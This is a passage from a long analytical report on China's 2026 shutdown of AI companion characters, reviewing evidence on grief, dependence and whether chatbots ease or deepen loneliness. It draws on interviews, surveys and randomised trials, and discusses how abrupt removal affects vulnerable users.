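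*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely. Some of them asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot, though 42 per cent of the written answers described little or no change in their social lives.

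This is good evidence that AI can displace human contact, but the participants weren't the people clinicians worry about. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone in love with a companion would probably refuse. Chen and Hiniker cite a more relevant 2026 experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues found that a relationship with an AI companion draws time and energy away from other people, though only in some groups.

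Clinicians can also accept that isolation often comes before companion use. The avoidance loop starts with someone who already finds people difficult, and the companion is expected to keep them that way. On this view, a product that discourages users from leaving could harm the loneliest users most. That supports limits on how companions behave, which would affect a contented user very little. It gives less support for taking companions away from adults who already have them, and the clinicians who describe these harms have mostly not asked for that. Xu recommends using AI as an "electronic diary" and then going out to meet friends. In Psychiatric Times, Frances and his co-author call for much stronger regulation but warn that withdrawing even a dangerous chatbot "has its own risks".

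## The case that removal harms lonely people

Few practising therapists publicly argued against removal in China between July and September 2026. Sutton came closest when she told TechRadar in August that being heard by a machine can be meaningful, but she was answering a general question about bans. Most of the argument came from a doctoral researcher, a psychology teacher and journalists, who relied on users' accounts rather than clinical work with them. They argued that companions gave some people relief they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and that the way companies removed them made the loss harder to bear.

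Chen Yu, a 26-year-old doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship with quantitative methods, gave the fullest version of this argument to Sixth Tone. She said users want to keep a relationship in which they feel remembered and can hope to go on being understood. She prefers better regulation to outright bans, but considers shutdowns unavoidable for now, so she asks platforms to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move characters elsewhere. Her warning about "the impact of a sudden rupture" is therefore mainly a criticism of how the companies ended the service.

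Phoebe Zhang, a senior reporter at the South China Morning Post, criticised the policy in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (2026). She called on policymakers to explore how to support people who seek social comfort, rather than only dealing with AI misuse on the surface. She wrote partly from experience, having "dabbled" in AI relationships for a year and enjoyed the role-play. Her point would hold even if companions didn't help their users, because lonely users would still need support after losing them.

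### Relief, and who can replace it

Someone who describes a problem and is answered with understanding and without ridicule no longer has to hide the problem or face it alone. The relief depends on her feeling understood, whether or not the listener feels anything.

Cheng Lu, a user interviewed for China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), started talking to a character from a television drama in March 2025, when her family life, studies and friendships were all going badly. People she had confided in called her melodramatic, and she had nobody else to tell. She said she could drop her guard completely with the character. Another user in the article told her companion that she loved crayfish, and a week later it suggested them for lunch. She doubted that a living person would have remembered.

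Cai Lianghua, who has taught psychology in Chengdu for many years, said in Cover News' *付费“复活”AI恋人* (2026) that brief, moderate use of AI companions can ease loneliness for people who temporarily lack company. She said it can also let some people practise expressing themselves, as a step towards real relationships. Cover News doesn't describe her as a clinician, and she cited no studies for these claims.

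The relief has limits. Yao (2025), in *A minefield of AI mindfulness*, describes a man who kept calling a mental health hotline to tell the counsellor how much AI had helped him. When she asked why he still called, he said AI wasn't the same and he sometimes needed a real person to listen. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* also reports that some people felt worse after confiding in chatbots.

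The hotline caller had at least two places to take his troubles, but a user with only one confidant has nobody left to confide in when it disappears, so the same shutdown hurts the loneliest users most. A user from Hebei surnamed Wang told Sixth Tone that she has few friends at school and that her Doubao character had acted as her psychologist late at night. Her life gradually became boring without it. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a feature by the Chinese outlet 冷杉RECORD, describes Zhan Wei, a woman in Shenzhen who had just arranged a relative's affairs after a death in the family. When she went to tell her companion about it, she found that the platform had closed the chat three days earlier.

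These users could all still talk to a sympathetic chatbot. ByteDance and Alibaba left their general assistants running, as Just Security points out, so Wang could have typed her worries into Doubao at midnight, but without the character she knew or its memory of her. The plain assistant might be enough for someone who mainly wants to calm down before bed, but it is a much poorer substitute for someone who values being remembered, which is what Chen Yu thinks users miss.

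The people in these articles may not be the loneliest users either. Reporters found many of them through social media, where they were already talking to others about their loss. An isolated widower who never posts would be hard for a journalist to find.

### Access to mental health care in China

A counsellor could in principle help someone through the loss of an AI companion, but China has few counsellors. Caixin's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's 2020 atlas of mental health services, which lists about 8.6 mental health professionals for every 100,000 people in China, against 112 in Japan and 224 in Germany. Countries report these numbers themselves and may not count the same occupations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. According to the Chinese government's health programme, the prevalence of depression is 2.1 per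 cent and that of anxiety disorders is 4.98 per cent. That is roughly 240 people with depression for each professional, not counting people who are lonely but not depressed.

In *对话智能体在抑郁症诊治中的伦理挑战与治理策略*, Yuan Jieling and Chen Haidan of Peking University also describe a serious imbalance between supply and demand in mental health services. They see chatbots as a promising response, but list patients' dependence on chatbots among the ethical problems.

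Cost is another barrier. An hour of therapy can cost hundreds or thousands of yuan, Caixin reports, while AI services are free or cost tens of yuan a month. One recent graduate told Yao that she couldn't afford to keep paying 200 yuan (about $28) an hour, and that some sessions had felt like "paying to be scolded". Jiaqi, a 24-year-old woman interviewed by Cover News, pays 35 yuan a month for her AI boyfriend.

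Lack of time, as well as money, can keep people from therapy. A 26-year-old designer in Shanghai with bipolar disorder told Yao that she mostly goes to hospital for prescriptions because she doesn't have time for therapy. She talks to a chatbot on the subway after work.

In March 2026 the National Health Commission and 24 other departments published a plan to build a nationwide system of psychological services and crisis intervention by 2030, but the companies removed custom personas four years before that date. A count of professionals doesn't measure how long patients wait or how many stay away out of shame. Many people who lost a companion need company rather than treatment, and more psychiatrists wouldn't provide that. The shortage matters most for users who were already unwell and used a companion in place of care.

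*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026), a viewpoint article from the psychiatry department at the University of Massachusetts Chan Medical School, makes the same argument about AI tools for mental health in general. It predicts that ending such a tool will do the most harm to people in rural areas and poor communities, who have few other sources of help. It recommends that providers identify users at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts or severe depression, and connect them with human services before the tool ends.

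### Grief that other people don't accept

In the 1980s the American gerontologist Kenneth Doka used the term disenfranchised grief for grief over a loss that a person can't openly acknowledge or mourn, and for which others offer no support. It can arise because other people don't recognise the relationship, as when someone's secret lover dies. They may also recognise it but not think the loss serious, as often happens with a miscarriage or the death of a pet. Or they may think the mourner incapable of grief, as people sometimes assume of young children.

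Doka argued that this kind of grief is harder to bear because the circumstances that intensify it also remove the usual support. After a death in the family, relatives visit, employers give time off, and a funeral lets people talk about the person who has died. A mourner whose loss nobody recognises gets none of this, and may also hide her grief out of shame, so nobody knows she needs comforting.

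The loss of an AI companion fits Doka's account closely. Many people would say that there was no relationship and that nobody has died. Several users told 冷杉RECORD that they stopped mentioning their conversations with their companions because people around them had reacted with incomprehension or contempt. One woman's mother decided that her daughter was delusional. A woman who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong had told nobody about her companion of several months. A month after the shutdown, she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables and didn't notice. At night she reads their old conversations until she falls asleep.

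Some users who campaigned against the shutdowns said they were not emotionally dependent on their characters and were defending their "digital intellectual property". This may have been a sensible tactic, since the rules treat emotional dependence as a harm, but it meant publicly denying the attachment that made the loss painful.

Chen Yu draws on the same idea when she says society doesn't recognise this grief. She told Sixth Tone, "Only when (their distress is) acknowledged can users recover". Her claim is too strong, because people do recover from losses they never mention. Many users also had some recognition, if only from each other. On 19 August, the Qixi festival, a Chinese equivalent of Valentine's Day, users posted their last conversations with AI partners online and mourned them together.

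Users who had made copies of dead relatives are in a different position, because everyone around them accepts that they have been bereaved, though others may not accept that they could lose the same person twice. Yang Shuming's boyfriend died in a car accident at the end of June. She gave a character his voice, his history and their shared memories, hoping it would help her recover. Four days after she finished it, she received the shutdown notice. She told China Newsweek that it felt like losing him again.

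These copies may also delay grieving. *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, describes the shutdown as a farewell that users had postponed. Luo Mengmeng had made a copy of her grandfather, who died of lung cancer in 2023 before she could see him one last time. At midnight on the day of the shutdown, she sent him one word, "Grandpa", and got an error message. Long before she made the copy, she was avoiding his death by travelling constantly and staying away from her grandparents' house so that she could remember it as it was. The copy may have prolonged this avoidance, or it may have let her keep going, as she believes.

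The same report describes Li Hui, who refused to see her father the last time he asked. He died in a road accident in 2015. She later told a copy of him that she was sorry, which she had never said to him, and that she now had a home and a child. Therapists sometimes ask bereaved clients to write a letter to the dead person or speak to an empty chair for a similar purpose, but those exercises usually have an end, and a therapist is present for it.

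### A loss imposed from outside

People who have been repeatedly ignored or left come to expect it, and a companion that always answers can be an exception. If a company then removes that companion without asking them, they have been left again. When Jiaqi and her boyfriend broke up, he told her she had "too many emotions". She came to regard an AI as a completely safe lover because it wouldn't get tired or angry. Then her subscription lapsed, and the character that used to joke with her could only ask what it could do for her.

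Lin Min, a senior counsellor at Chongqing Medical University, saw something similar in a client before the rules existed. His chatbot kept failing to register what he had told it, however often he explained, which resembled his earlier experience of people treating him as unimportant. "He doesn't expect a machine to hurt him the same way people have," Lin told Yao. Her account is about a forgetful chatbot, so applying it to a shutdown is an inference. But it suggests that a person can experience a technical failure as a rejection, and a shutdown is harder to overlook than a memory lapse.

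For this reason, therapists usually use the last phase of counselling to review with the client what has changed and plan how the client will manage alone. The Massachusetts psychiatry article cites an interview study in which clients who had agreed on the ending with their counsellor felt prepared for it, while those whose counsellor had imposed it felt disappointed and worried.

Users of AI companions show a similar pattern. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of what people wrote in online companion communities, found a greater sense of closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. Those who thought the change could be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. Some of the difference in closure may arise because people who end a relationship are often ready for it to be over. But the finding about reversibility is relevant to China, where unconfirmed rumours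 spread that the shutdown was temporary. Li lost her character Scaramouche when Doubao's custom personas disappeared. On the last day she promised him that she would find him again, and she then tried one platform after another.

The Massachusetts authors recommend reducing use gradually where possible. If a provider can't do that, it should at least explain why the service is ending, tell users that their distress is reasonable, and help them plan how to cope afterwards. ByteDance gave less than two weeks' notice and only a vague explanation. Some users still never got to say goodbye. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes one of them, Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She compared the separation to parents forcing a couple apart.

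The recommendations come from psychotherapy practice and are presented as a proposal, not a tested treatment. They also concern tools meant to improve mental health. A romantic companion has no treatment goal, so the purpose of a planned ending is less clear.

Wang Dengke, who founded the Chinese companion app 独响, told Cover News that a company shouldn't win customers by presenting an AI as a friend or lover, then treat it as data it may delete at any time. He has a commercial interest in saying that companions matter, though his principle would also make it harder for him to close his own app.

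### Grief or withdrawal

One objection to all this evidence is that distress at losing a companion doesn't show that the companion was good for the user, since people also suffer when they give up cigarettes or gambling. Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, used the language of addiction herself in The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), calling the withdrawal process "just too painful". She planned to take up hobbies and never again invest her feelings in an AI tool.

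Cai told Cover News that feeling heartbroken when a connection with an AI ends is a normal psychological reaction. Later in the same interview, she listed heartache and emptiness after an interruption among the signs of excessive dependence. Both statements may be true, but then users can't tell from heartache alone whether they are reacting normally or are too dependent.

The Massachusetts psychiatry article separates three things a user might experience. Grief is the emotional reaction to losing an AI agent the person was attached to. Dependency is relying on the agent for support or to get through the day. Addiction-like use involves preoccupation, loss of control and distress when the person cuts down. The article treats AI addiction as a hypothesis because it isn't a recognised diagnosis. These definitions, along with what is known about bereavement and other habits, suggest rough ways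 to tell grief from withdrawal.

| What to look at | Grief is more likely if | Withdrawal is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the loss | It was steady or falling | It kept growing, and attempts to cut down failed |
| A replacement chatbot | It gives little comfort, because it is a different character | It brings relief quickly |
| Distress afterwards | It returns with reminders of the companion | It is mostly restlessness and craving, and fades within weeks |

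The Yangtse Evening Post interviewed a Ms Liu for *把逝去亲人“留”在AI里的人* (2026). Her boyfriend died in June, and she talked to an AI copy of him, often at first and then only when she missed him badly. She called it a painkiller and said it couldn't replace him. This looks like grief rather than addiction, because her use was falling before ByteDance ended it, when one would expect an addict's use to rise.

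Chen, the user who had copied her former boyfriend, is harder to classify. Her chatting had become compulsive before the shutdown, which suggests withdrawal, but no replacement felt the same to her, which suggests grief. The replacement test can mislead, though, because the other apps may simply have been worse, and disliking them doesn't show that a user is grieving. Tang, who used her Doubao characters for writing fiction, gave up on Maoxiang because it had advertisements and its characters kept slipping out of role. People can also have both reactions at once, as someone might after leaving a partner with whom they drank every night.

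Even a clear diagnosis of grief wouldn't show that the companion was good for its user, since people also grieve for partners who treated them badly. Research on earlier shutdowns, reviewed in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), indicates that users can experience a companion's disappearance as the loss of a relationship, but a relationship can be real to someone and still keep them isolated. To find out whether a companion did this, researchers would have to compare users' sleep, work and contact with other people before the loss and several months after, and follow similar users who kept their companions. If those who lost a companion were doing better once the first distress had passed, the objection would be right about them. Wang Dengke proposes much the same standard for companions still in use, asking whether the relationship adds to a person's life or gradually replaces it.

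The objection is much weaker against the complaint about suddenness. Doctors don't usually stop a dependent patient's sedatives overnight, even when they are sure the patient would be better off without them, because abrupt withdrawal can be dangerous. If companions are as addictive as their critics fear, that is a reason to reduce their use gradually and watch for users in crisis. Yan Yongqi, the 19-year-old who said she had felt unable to go on living, would have needed that care whether she was grieving or in withdrawal.

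## Whether AI companions relieve loneliness or deepen it

The two sides disagree more about how a companion affects a lonely person over months than about whether it can comfort them for an evening. Researchers have run experiments lasting from 15 minutes to four weeks and surveyed users for up to a year. Results for companions tend to be worse in the longer studies, but the longest studies also have the weakest methods, so the extra time may not be the reason.

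### How researchers measure loneliness

Some lonely people are embarrassed to say so, and others don't think of themselves as lonely, so questionnaires ask about experiences that go with loneliness. Most of the studies below used some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) used a version with eight statements, including "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out". People answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (always). The researcher reverses the scores for statements that suggest less loneliness, such as "I am an outgoing person", then adds up all eight. Totals run from 8 to 32, and Hu's students averaged about 21. Other versions have three or six statements.

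The same statements about loneliness can measure two different things, depending on whether people describe their lives in general or how they feel at that moment. A widower who has just had a pleasant conversation may truthfully say that he often feels left out but doesn't right now. So an experiment that measures loneliness right after a chat can show a clear benefit while a survey about ordinary life shows none, and the two results can both be correct.

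A companion's effects may also change over time. Its novelty wears off over weeks, while friends who stop calling usually do so over months, so a 15-minute experiment can't detect whether a companion displaces friendships. Researchers also have less control in longer studies. They can randomly assign people to use a chatbot for two weeks, but could hardly do so for two years, so in the longest studies they can only observe what people choose to do.

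### Relief within minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of relief. In one experiment, online workers rated how lonely they felt at that moment, spent 15 minutes in one of five ways, including talking to a chatbot, and then rated their loneliness again. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, was instructed to be a creative and very talkative companion named Jessie.

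| What participants did for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot, knowing what it was | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Used YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly as much as talking to another participant did. The change from watching YouTube was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the chatbot and the human. The human was also a stranger on a website for paid tasks, which is an undemanding comparison. The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension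 check, though the results held when most of them were included.

A later experiment with 1,381 people tested why the chats helped. All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant told to stay formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1. A bot that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversion made no difference. Participants rated the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, and the assistant 25. This gap statistically accounted for most of the companion's advantage. These results give some experimental support to Sutton's view of being heard. They also suggest that Doubao's users lost something valuable when ByteDance removed their characters and left the plain assistant, although Doubao's assistant is presumably warmer than one told to show no emotion.

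De Freitas and colleagues also ran the experiment for a week. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who finished the week with Jessie, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were about five points below the control group's, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

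The relief didn't build up over the week, though. Most of the benefit from one chat had gone by the start of the next, and loneliness fell about as fast in the control group as it did among people who talked to Jessie. The researchers suggest that being asked about their feelings every day may itself make people feel cared for.

People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with a friendly bot can probably guess what the researchers hope to see. To check for this, De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment that asked about loneliness only afterwards, and people who had used the companion still reported less of it than the comparison group. In the week-long experiment, 23 per cent of the people assigned to Jessie dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the control group, but the results were similar with the dropouts included.

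### What remains after two to four weeks

A trial at the University of British Columbia had people use a chatbot for longer and included a better comparison. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li studied 296 students in their first semester, when old friends are often far away and new friendships haven't formed. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers instructed the chatbot to listen actively and be a supportive friend.

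404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about nine per cent among students who texted each other, and by about two per cent among both those who texted Sam, a chatbot, and those who kept a journal. Without the journal group, the two per cent drop might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li says the research team had expected Sam to help about as much as another first-year student.

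Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students felt less negative straight after texting Sam, a chatbot, but that these improvements in mood didn't accumulate. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' messages to each other, but the students showed much less empathy to Sam than to a human partner. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students in the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

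The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have given them an advantage over Sam. Few of the students were severely lonely, and they had a willing stranger of the same age to text only because the researchers supplied one. For a user with few friends, such as Wang from Hebei, the more realistic alternative is the journal, which was no worse than the chatbot in this trial.

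*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a much larger trial of whether a chatbot's warmth matters over a month. Hannah Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's behaviour in measured steps using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a language model's internal activity while it writes. The versions ranged from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in getting closer to the user.

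The warm versions had no detectable effect on what the researchers called social health, which combined the eight-item UCLA loneliness scale with questions about friends and family. Users of the warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations better than users of the distant ones, with a plausible range from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

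Users of warm versions, however, became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the four weeks even as they found the chatbot less engaging. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. Combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics added about one extra person in every 11 to that group. This is probably the closest any experiment has come to the emotional dependence that Article 8 is meant to prevent, although most of the group were far from the kind of dependence that disrupts a life.

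The researchers randomly assigned people to warm or distant chatbots, so that comparison can't show how either differs from having no chatbot. To estimate that, they used a separate group of 1,506 people who had one conversation and came back a month later. Daily conversations about emotional matters brought no benefit over a single conversation. People who discussed politics with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly better emotional health. But the comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker because the researchers did not randomly divide people between the two studies.

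In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample. But this study also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could have caused the drop.

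Some differences between the randomly assigned groups are more informative, though all were tiny. At equal levels of use, people who had one of the voices ended a little less lonely than people who typed. People assigned a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, ended a little lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that a month of emotional conversations left people with marginally worse emotional health than a month of political ones. Perhaps being prompted every day to examine their lives makes people notice what is missing. People who turn to a companion because they have something to say may react differently from people following a researcher's schedule.

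### Why heavy users can be lonelier without any harm from the chatbot

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. Of the trial's results, this one best fits the case for limits. The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants chose how much time to spend, so the finding is a correlation and doesn't show that more time with ChatGPT caused either outcome.

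In an invented example, 40 of 100 chatbot users are lonely at the start. Lonely people have more reason to talk to the chatbot, so half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 60. That makes 26 heavy users, 20 of them lonely. If the chatbot changes nothing, a survey a year later will find that 77 per cent of heavy users are lonely, compared with 27 per cent of light users. It would be wrong to read this gap as an effect of the chatbot, because it exists only because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users.

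The gap could persist even if the chatbot helped. In the second row of the table, the chatbot ends loneliness for a quarter of the lonely heavy users, but heavy users as a group still look much worse off than light users. In the last two rows, a researcher instead assigns each person to a group by coin toss, so each group starts with about 20 lonely people out of 50.

| Who decides, and what the chatbot does | Heavy users lonely at the end | Light users lonely at the end |
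|---|---|---|
| Users decide, and it changes nothing | 20 of 26 (77%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| Users decide, and it helps a quarter of lonely heavy users | 15 of 26 (58%) | 20 of 74 (27%) |
| A coin decides, and it changes nothing | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| A coin decides, and it helps a quarter of lonely heavy users | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Researchers can partly correct for this by asking how lonely people were at the start and comparing those with similar answers. In the first row, everyone who began lonely stayed lonely, whether or not they used the chatbot heavily, so that comparison would correctly find no effect. Fang and colleagues made this adjustment, and the link between heavy use and loneliness remained. But the adjustment can't account for events during the study. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, for example, the break-up may cause them both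 to become lonelier and to talk to the chatbot more.

Researchers can't make the adjustment from a single survey. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and these users had lower well-being than the rest. The difference was larger among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, which is the kind of selection that the invented example assumes.

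Two other findings from the survey complicate the case against companions. More intensive use of chatbots in general went with higher well-being, so the amount of use wasn't the problem by itself. Also, half of the users described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", including nearly half of those whose main reason for using it was something other than companionship. More people therefore had some sort of companion than said so, and the survey did not compare people with companions to people without them.

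Stanford HAI announced the research in August 2026, after it was published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The headline said that companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users. The survey measured well-being with six questions, only one of them about loneliness. Participants answered them once, so the results can show that vulnerable users who seek companionship are doing badly, but not whether they were doing better before.

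The same caution applies to a study of Replika users described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The users' Reddit posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The university calls the work one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. But many of the 18 users the researchers interviewed had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Unless the comparison groups were going through similar troubles, these could explain the difference.

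### A year of ordinary use

The best long-term evidence comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026). Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, which let them check whether a rise in social chatbot use came before or after a rise in loneliness.

The researchers found a link in both directions, but only on one of their two measures. When people used chatbots more for company, they reported more emotional isolation four months later, and when they felt more isolated, they later used chatbots more. The study measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of how connected people felt to others, low scores predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use didn't predict lower scores. In the Association for Psychological Science's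 *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains this difference by saying that the broader measure captures a stable part of someone's self-image, which a chatbot would hardly change within months. That is plausible, but single questions also give noisier answers, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about equal in both directions. He avoided calling the pattern a spiral because other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. So the study supports a weak version of Xu's avoidance loop. If the loop were as strong as some clinicians fear, it should have shown up on both measures within a year, at least among the heaviest users. But a survey of the general population may include few of them.

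The year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, which found less contact with people among the most intensive users, gives weaker evidence about loneliness than about displacement of human contact. Zhang and colleagues again measured overall well-being. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later, after accounting for earlier well-being and later use. There was only an indirect link through continued use, and it was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations. About a quarter of the people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI by then.

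### What studies of Chinese users add

All of the trials above took place outside China. Three Chinese studies from 2026 cover people more like those affected by the shutdowns, but none randomly assigned participants to a chatbot, and their results conflict.

The least favourable study is Xiao's (2026) *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, a survey of 843 people aged 18 to 29 who used companion apps such as Xingye and Maoxiang. Heavier users were lonelier, with a moderate correlation of 0.35. Their belief that AI had taken time away from seeing people accounted for about a third of the link. App use was much more weakly correlated with how often they actually met friends or family (−0.11). Lonely people may blame the chatbot for an isolation that has other causes. Xiao asked everything in a single survey and included no one who didn't use a companion,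 so the invented example could describe this result almost exactly.

By contrast, older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company reported less loneliness than those who did not. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over, carried out between March and May 2026, shortly before the shutdowns. Of these, 168 used AI for company, and 84 per cent of the users chose Doubao. On a three-item UCLA loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9, users averaged 5.0 and non-users 5.9. After the researchers adjusted for health, income, living arrangements and similar differences, the gap was about 1.2 points.

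The Guangzhou users were less lonely than the non-users, even though they had fewer friends and relatives to rely on. Selection of the kind in the invented example would have made them look lonelier. The gap was largest among people with the weakest networks, at 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 among people with strong ones. This is the best evidence so far that AI companions help isolated people in China.

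This is still only one survey, and selection can also make a companion look more helpful than it is. Older people who tried Doubao and found no comfort in it had probably stopped using it and been counted as non-users. Users were also better educated and more confident with technology than non-users, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. A quarter of users had someone to help them operate the app, and that person may also have kept them company, though the pattern by network strength held when the researchers excluded those users.

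Among users in the same survey, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI tended to be lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point dependence scale was associated with about 0.75 more points of loneliness, while how often they used AI made no clear difference. The scale measured distress when the service was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations. These results support the distinction between dependence and long use, and raise doubt about the two-hour reminder in Article 18, which is based on time alone. But loneliness may also lead people to become dependent.

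Hu's study surveyed 1,200 vocational students in Jiangxi and Guangdong three times over one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had recently used a general chatbot such as Doubao or DeepSeek. Those who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were slightly less lonely at the third, by about 0.9 points on a scale of 8 to 32 for each standard deviation of perceived support. The study found no clear link between perceived support at the first survey and loneliness at the second. In both intervals, students who felt supported by AI also became more anxious about social situations, and anxious students later became lonelier. AI support may therefore relieve loneliness and encourage avoidance in the same group of people, as both sides of the dispute would partly expect.

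Only students who already had strong support from family and friends became less lonely. For those with weak support, the link between feeling supported by AI and loneliness was close to zero. The chatbot didn't appear to harm them, but it didn't help them either, which is the reverse of what the Guangzhou survey found. Hu measured how supported students felt by AI, not how much they used it, and a student with good relationships may find any source of support easier to accept. Hu also recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, so the results look more certain than they are. Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were nearly identical at the second and third surveys, yet the share of students above the usual cut-off rose from 55 to 73 per cent.

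### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

Most people seem to feel somewhat less lonely in the first few minutes with a chatbot, provided it makes them feel heard. Over weeks, the average effect is close to zero, but individual users may still change in opposite directions. If a month with a companion made one user in ten much less lonely and another one in ten much lonelier, the average change in a trial could still be close to zero.

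People with few alternatives may gain the most from AI companions. The Guangzhou survey suggests this, and so does a large Japanese study which, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, found the strongest link between companion use and well-being among very lonely adults. A few users may also benefit in a way that loneliness scores don't measure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that 3 per cent of Replika users in one study said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Nobody can check what those people would have done without it, but a benefit that large would matter even if it were rare.

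Isolated people may also be most at risk. The Character.AI survey found that users with small social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and tell them personal things, and that people who used chatbots for companionship and disclosed a lot had the lowest well-being. It found no sign that chatbot companionship offset the low well-being that usually accompanies a small network. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who tended to form strong emotional attachments ended up lonelier.

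These findings conflict less if a companion's effect depends on how someone uses it, rather than on how lonely she is at the start. Someone who can put it away may gain some relief, while someone who becomes distressed without it is more likely to be lonely. That fits the accounts of Li, who credited her character with lifting her out of self-doubt, and Chen, who clung to a copy of her former boyfriend. This explanation is still a guess, because loneliness may cause the distress rather than result from it. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* grades the evidence for relief as emerging. It treats dependence and displacement as documented in some groups, though without a reliable estimate of how often companions cause them.

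### Whether the trials resemble two years with a chosen character

Li talked to Scaramouche for more than five hours a day. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours over four weeks, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. Participants in the Jessie trial spent less than two hours with Jessie over the week. These trials could not have detected harms or benefits that appear only after hundreds of hours of use.

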